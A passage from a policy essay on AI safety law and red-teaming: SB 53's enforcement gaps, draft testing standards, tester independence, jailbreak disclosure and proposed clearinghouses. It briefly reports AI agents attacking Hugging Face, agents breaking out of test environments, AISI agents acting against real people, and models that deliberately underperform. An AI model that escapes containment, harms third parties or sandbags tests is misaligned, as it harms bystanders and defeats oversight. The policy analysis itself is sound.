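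*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best account of the reasoning behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad methods because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is designed to gather evidence first. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own procedures and requires them to disclose what they did. Lawmakers can later use these disclosures to write better rules. Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives incident reports, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

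The usefulness of disclosure laws depends on how informative the disclosures are. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their testing effort in September 2026 in units that can't be compared, and lawmakers couldn't use more disclosures of that kind to determine which company tested better. SB 53 could still produce useful evidence about incidents and about which promises companies are willing to make.

People disagree about whether the law verifies companies' claims. Singer and colleagues write that the approach gives government bodies the power to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a convincing description of the law, which doesn't require an audit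 or let officials test a model themselves. The Carnegie report partly concedes this by recommending that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The report also lists choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Some of these are hard to settle without new legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts would have let the attorney general issue rules on the law's definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. A developer that trains a dangerous model using slightly less computing power than the law's threshold could therefore remain outside the law until the legislature acts.

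The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that clause wouldn't have covered the attack, although another might have. Singer and colleagues recommend that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which may require a broader definition of a reportable incident.

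SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version in December 2025, and its main announced differences from California's law were faster reporting and a dedicated regulator. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office within the state's financial regulator would oversee them. Such an office could develop the expertise to recognize a weak safety framework, while an attorney general with many other duties may not have that expertise. But the New York law shares California's basic design, in which the developer writes the safety procedure and the state holds the developer to it.

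### Enforcing a procedure that the developer wrote

A state can easily check whether a company has a framework and has published it. How easily the state can check whether the company followed the framework depends on its wording. The table gives four hypothetical promises and what California's attorney general would need in order to prove that a company had broken each one.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Difficulty |
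|---|---|---|
| Outside experts will attack each new model for at least 40 hours before release | Time records that show fewer hours | Low |
| The company will publish every universal jailbreak that outside testers find, once it has fixed it | A tester's report of a jailbreak that the company left out | Moderate, because testers may have signed confidentiality agreements |
| The company will use state-of-the-art red-teaming | Expert testimony on what was state of the art at the time | High |
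| The company will release a model only if its safeguards are sufficient | Proof that no reasonable person could have thought so | Very high |

Real frameworks contain a lot of wording like that in the last two rows. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" and Anthropic's "strong argument" leave the judgement to each company's leaders. The attorney general could act if those leaders had skipped the assessment, but would struggle to show that their judgement was wrong.

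A law like SB 53 can also discourage precise promises. A company that promises 40 hours of testing breaks the law if it delivers 35, but it could probably deliver five without breaking the law if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. Fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for a frontier developer, but its lawyers would still prefer the vaguer wording. A company can also rewrite its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient, though it must publish and explain material changes within 30 days, so the public can at least see what it dropped.

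SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. If a developer said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak when it had their report of one in its files, the attorney general could prove the case without deciding how safe the model was. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it might well exempt a company that described a classifier as working without knowing about a fault like the one Anthropic found after eleven months.

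Legislators could make such frameworks much easier to enforce, without writing a test themselves, by requiring each developer to state a minimum number of hours for outside testing, describe the attacker it is defending against, and name the events that trigger a retest. The developer would choose the numbers, and the state would hold it to them. Some developers would choose low numbers, but customers, journalists and lawmakers could compare them, which they can't do with a vague term like "appropriate". Somebody else would still have to show that a developer's minimum, say 40 hours, was too low.

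## Who writes shared procedures and who carries out the tests

California can hold a developer to a promise of 40 hours of outside testing, but it has no shared procedure for judging that promise. Several standards bodies and government institutes are working on one. Most of their drafts cover vocabulary, planning and reporting, and leave the attacks to the testers.

### The drafts and their present stage

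The most direct attempt at a shared procedure is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification on red-teaming AI systems from a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies. ISO/IEC registered the project on April 15, 2025. It covers definitions, objectives, attack routes, and how to plan, run and report a test. Because it applies to all types of AI system, from chatbots to face-recognition cameras, it can't easily prescribe particular jailbreaks. A technical specification also carries less weight than a full international standard, because standards bodies use the format for subjects that are still changing.

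Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a companion to 42119-7 for generative systems that take text and produce text. The news site Smart Cities World reports that the committee discussed it at a plenary in Singapore in April 2026. The document is meant to standardise how testers run benchmarks and red-teaming, so that others can reproduce and compare the results. According to ISO/IEC, it will contain requirements as well as guidance and will cover how to interpret results. It builds on 42119-7, so a delay to that project could delay it too.

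MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has gone furthest in standardizing the attacks. In February, it introduced a method that starts by classifying jailbreaks, arguing that ad hoc testing produces results that are hard to defend (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes an earlier version, in which testers first measured how safely a system answered plain requests. They then sent it a standard set of attacks, such as role-play and encoded text, and graded the answers by the same criteria.

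The baseline makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose two models each answer 12% of the disguised harmful requests, but one also answers 11% of the plain ones while the other answers almost none. The first model's safeguards are weak even without a jailbreak, while the second's work well until somebody disguises the request. But the February method covers only attacks in a single message, so it would miss weaknesses like those Cisco found by continuing the conversation.

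NIST has concentrated on other, related kinds of test. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A second publication, described in NIST's *New Report*, offers statistical models for analysing benchmark results. In August 2026 the agency sought comments on the TEVV-Athlon framework, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations.

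*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on October 12, 2026, identifies the practices that AISI thinks developers most urgently need, especially those for risks that arise while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work out the details of these practices with developers and others. It is not seeking to make them mandatory, but they could later inform formal standards.

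| Effort | Latest known stage | What it would fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Registered project, April 2025 | Vocabulary, process, reporting | Attacks and pass marks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Registered project with a working group's draft | Process, interpretation and reporting for text systems | Images, sound and possibly the choice of attacks |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Method of February 2026, followed by version 1.0 | Attack set and judging | Attacks outside the set |
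| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft, comments closed March 31, 2026 | Process and reporting for automated benchmarks | Open-ended red-teaming |
| TEVV-Athlon | Draft for comment, August 2026 | Four stages of test design | The tests themselves |
| AI Security Institute plan | Published October 2026 | Nothing yet | Everything |

### Standardising the report but not the attack

A standard list of attacks has two serious drawbacks: developers can train on it, as they have with HarmBench, and it contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's staff, for example, found the "4chan mode" attack through informal exploration. Working through a list also leaves testers less time to look for new attacks. If SecureBio had needed ten of its 15 business days to complete a required set of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have had only five left for that search.

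Secret tests reduce the first problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. But secret tests still don't cover attacks that their writers didn't imagine.

There is also a case for waiting to write standards. In March 2025, AISI's director argued that nobody should expect mature standards for today's AI applications while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Events over the following year supported this view, because a standard written that spring would probably have barely covered agents that break out of their test environment and attack other companies.

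All these objections are much weaker against a standard that covers reporting, access and testers' competence but lets testers choose their attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already takes this approach with banks. It requires significant institutions to undergo red-team attacks on their computer systems and sets requirements for the testers and the documents they produce, but doesn't prescribe the attacks. AI testers would have a harder job, because a successful attack on a chatbot is harder to define than a break-in to a bank's computer systems.

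Both 42119-7 and TEVV-Athlon seem to take this approach. MLCommons takes the opposite one, and 42119-8 could take either, depending on how much it emphasizes comparability. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using a fixed set as a minimum and also requiring free attacks.

A shared format for findings would also allow a useful calculation. Suppose two teams attack the same model independently. The first finds 20 distinct jailbreaks and the second finds 15, of which five are the same. The second team has rediscovered a quarter of the first team's list. If it was equally likely to find any jailbreak, its 15 are about a quarter of all those within reach of such teams, which gives a total of 60:

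total ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 30 jailbreaks, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some jailbreaks are easier to find than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Even so, a reader learns more from this estimate than from the count of 30 alone. The calculation requires an agreed rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same, and a vocabulary standard could supply one.

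### Who chooses and pays the testers

Testers still need a model to attack, and before release only the developer can supply it. Safety claims made before release therefore rely almost entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies selected. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims in general rely entirely on these sources, which is too strong, because outsiders can attack any model once it is on sale, as FAR.AI did for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

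A testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to judge that developer's models leniently. Most of the available evidence documents ties between evaluators and developers but doesn't show whether those ties affect results. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at the evaluator METR.

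METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field is small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating models. That is a fair point about competence, but it doesn't make the ties harmless. METR's report on Hugging Face is somewhat reassuring because it contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' goals.

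Government testers avoid the problem of payment, but they still depend on companies for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but without guaranteed access it can't track the same safeguards from one model to the next.

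Outside testers also depend on what a developer's employees are allowed to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

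The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing a legitimate job. Either way, people at OpenAI may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. That would be a loss, because METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. METR's agreement with Anthropic reduces this risk by letting employees share confidential information.

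### How far interests explain the disorder

Governments' own institutes have no models to sell, yet they have not written a red-teaming procedure. NAAIMES, a network of public testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out red-teaming, even simple automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. Companies may have influenced some of the members, but the difficulty of the subject is a more likely explanation than developers' interests.

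Companies seem to benefit when nobody can compare their results. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded publicly available systems from leading vendors but published the grades without naming the systems. No system earned the top grade, "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good". Withholding the names was defensible for a trial version, because a grading error could have unfairly harmed a company. But customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer product.

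Developers' interests also differ. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and assessments by qualified third parties. Microsoft might gain from such a legal requirement, which would also bind its competitors and might reassure its business customers. Even so, its position suggests that not every large developer wants to keep testing vague.

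### Secrecy and the reporting of jailbreaks

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Criminals can use a published jailbreak immediately, possibly against several companies' models. A description of a defence can help attackers get round it, as the tests of MELON showed. Competitors could also copy a filter that was expensive to develop.

Giving outsiders a model can be dangerous too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a hacking test. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI announced on October 1 that it could resume most of the paused evaluations. The pause overlapped with the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic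 might withhold models, so concerns about containment may have been one reason for withholding them.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, harmful answers and details of filters, but they don't explain why a developer would hide the number of hours its testers worked or how long it took to fix a jailbreak. Similarly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a limited waiting period.

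Outside researchers currently face more obstacles than secrecy requires. Trying to extract harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may also be admitting a breach. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so the legal protections for people who report such flaws may not apply. Google instead directs people to tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a "thumbs-down" button that gives no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

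Even FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers, has limited influence over them. They listen to its findings but dispute how severe the problems are and decide alone when to fix them. The confidentiality terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Developers may have a legal reason not to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak for chemical weapons and then fails to fix it is in a worse position in court than one that never read the email about it. This could explain some of the silence, but so could a safety team too small to keep up with its email, and nobody outside the companies can say which matters more.

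The best evidence for the explanation based on interests is that Anthropic treats two kinds of jailbreak differently. It has an open reporting channel for hacking jailbreaks and a restrictive one for weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the hacking channel followed the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5. Soon after the same intervention, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, an improvement that required few resources.

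Security could explain part of the difference between the channels. A company can patch software after a hacking jailbreak reveals a flaw, but nobody can take back a recipe for a pathogen. That would justify stricter handling of prompts and answers, but not forbidding a researcher from ever mentioning that the jailbreak existed, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

### Accreditation, legal protection and public testing

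The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. This goes further than financial auditing, where a company chooses its own accredited auditor. AI auditors would have much less reason to please developers, because their next job would come from the clearinghouse.

The weakest part of the plan is that the fees would be voluntary for developers. A company that expected an embarrassing result could stay out, unless customers, insurers or a law required an audit. Accreditation also needs criteria for competence, and 42119-7, which might have informed them, is still unfinished.

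An accrediting body could test the testers without prescribing their methods. For example, it could give every applicant the same model with 20 planted weaknesses and accredit those who find at least 12 within a week. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions a related "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. The accreditation exam would usefully show whether testers can find the kinds of weakness that examiners think of, but not whether they can find new ones.

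Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a different clearinghouse that would handle jailbreaks. It would take reports throughout the year, grade them on a common scale, warn all affected developers at once and give them a limited time to respond before the researcher may publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. They base it on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC.

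This could produce the comparable figures that developers don't publish, without requiring anyone to standardise attacks. The counts would need careful interpretation, because popular models attract more researchers and so more reports. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for theft. Companies would still have to cooperate, because outsiders can't fix their filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would benefit from better terms, but the CERT/CC precedent supports their argument.

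Legal protection for good-faith testing would be cheaper. Developers could promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules, or legislators could require them to. The rules would need to exclude people who collect more harmful material than they need to demonstrate a flaw, or who publish it before the developer has fixed the flaw. The main difficulty is that criminals can also claim to be doing research. Registering researchers could help, provided an independent body, not the company under test, decides who qualifies.

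Public red-teaming addresses the shortage of testers and the narrowness of developers' lists. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three pilots organised by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024:

- With NIST, it enrolled 457 US residents in an online contest against three language models. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers.
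- At a security conference in October, it chose testers from the contest's 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. They attacked office software from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was any use for organising the attacks.
- With Singapore's media regulator, it ran an exercise on bias in nine countries and languages. The resulting data helped in building new benchmarks.

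Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises deliver meaningful results and could work in most countries that develop AI. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because several of them organised the pilots and their short paper gives no success rates or comparison with a developer's own red team. The Singapore exercise is the most convincing example, because an insult in one language may look harmless to a tester who speaks another. Regulators can learn much less from the pilots about weapons or hacking. Kennedy and colleagues note that most people able to run expert tests at scale work for AI developers.

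None of these remedies guarantees access to a model before release. *Guardrails for growth*, a report to the British Parliament published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, lists independent verification of safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's approach. A right of access would let AISI test each new model without waiting for an invitation. It would also increase the number of dangerous tests the institute has to contain.
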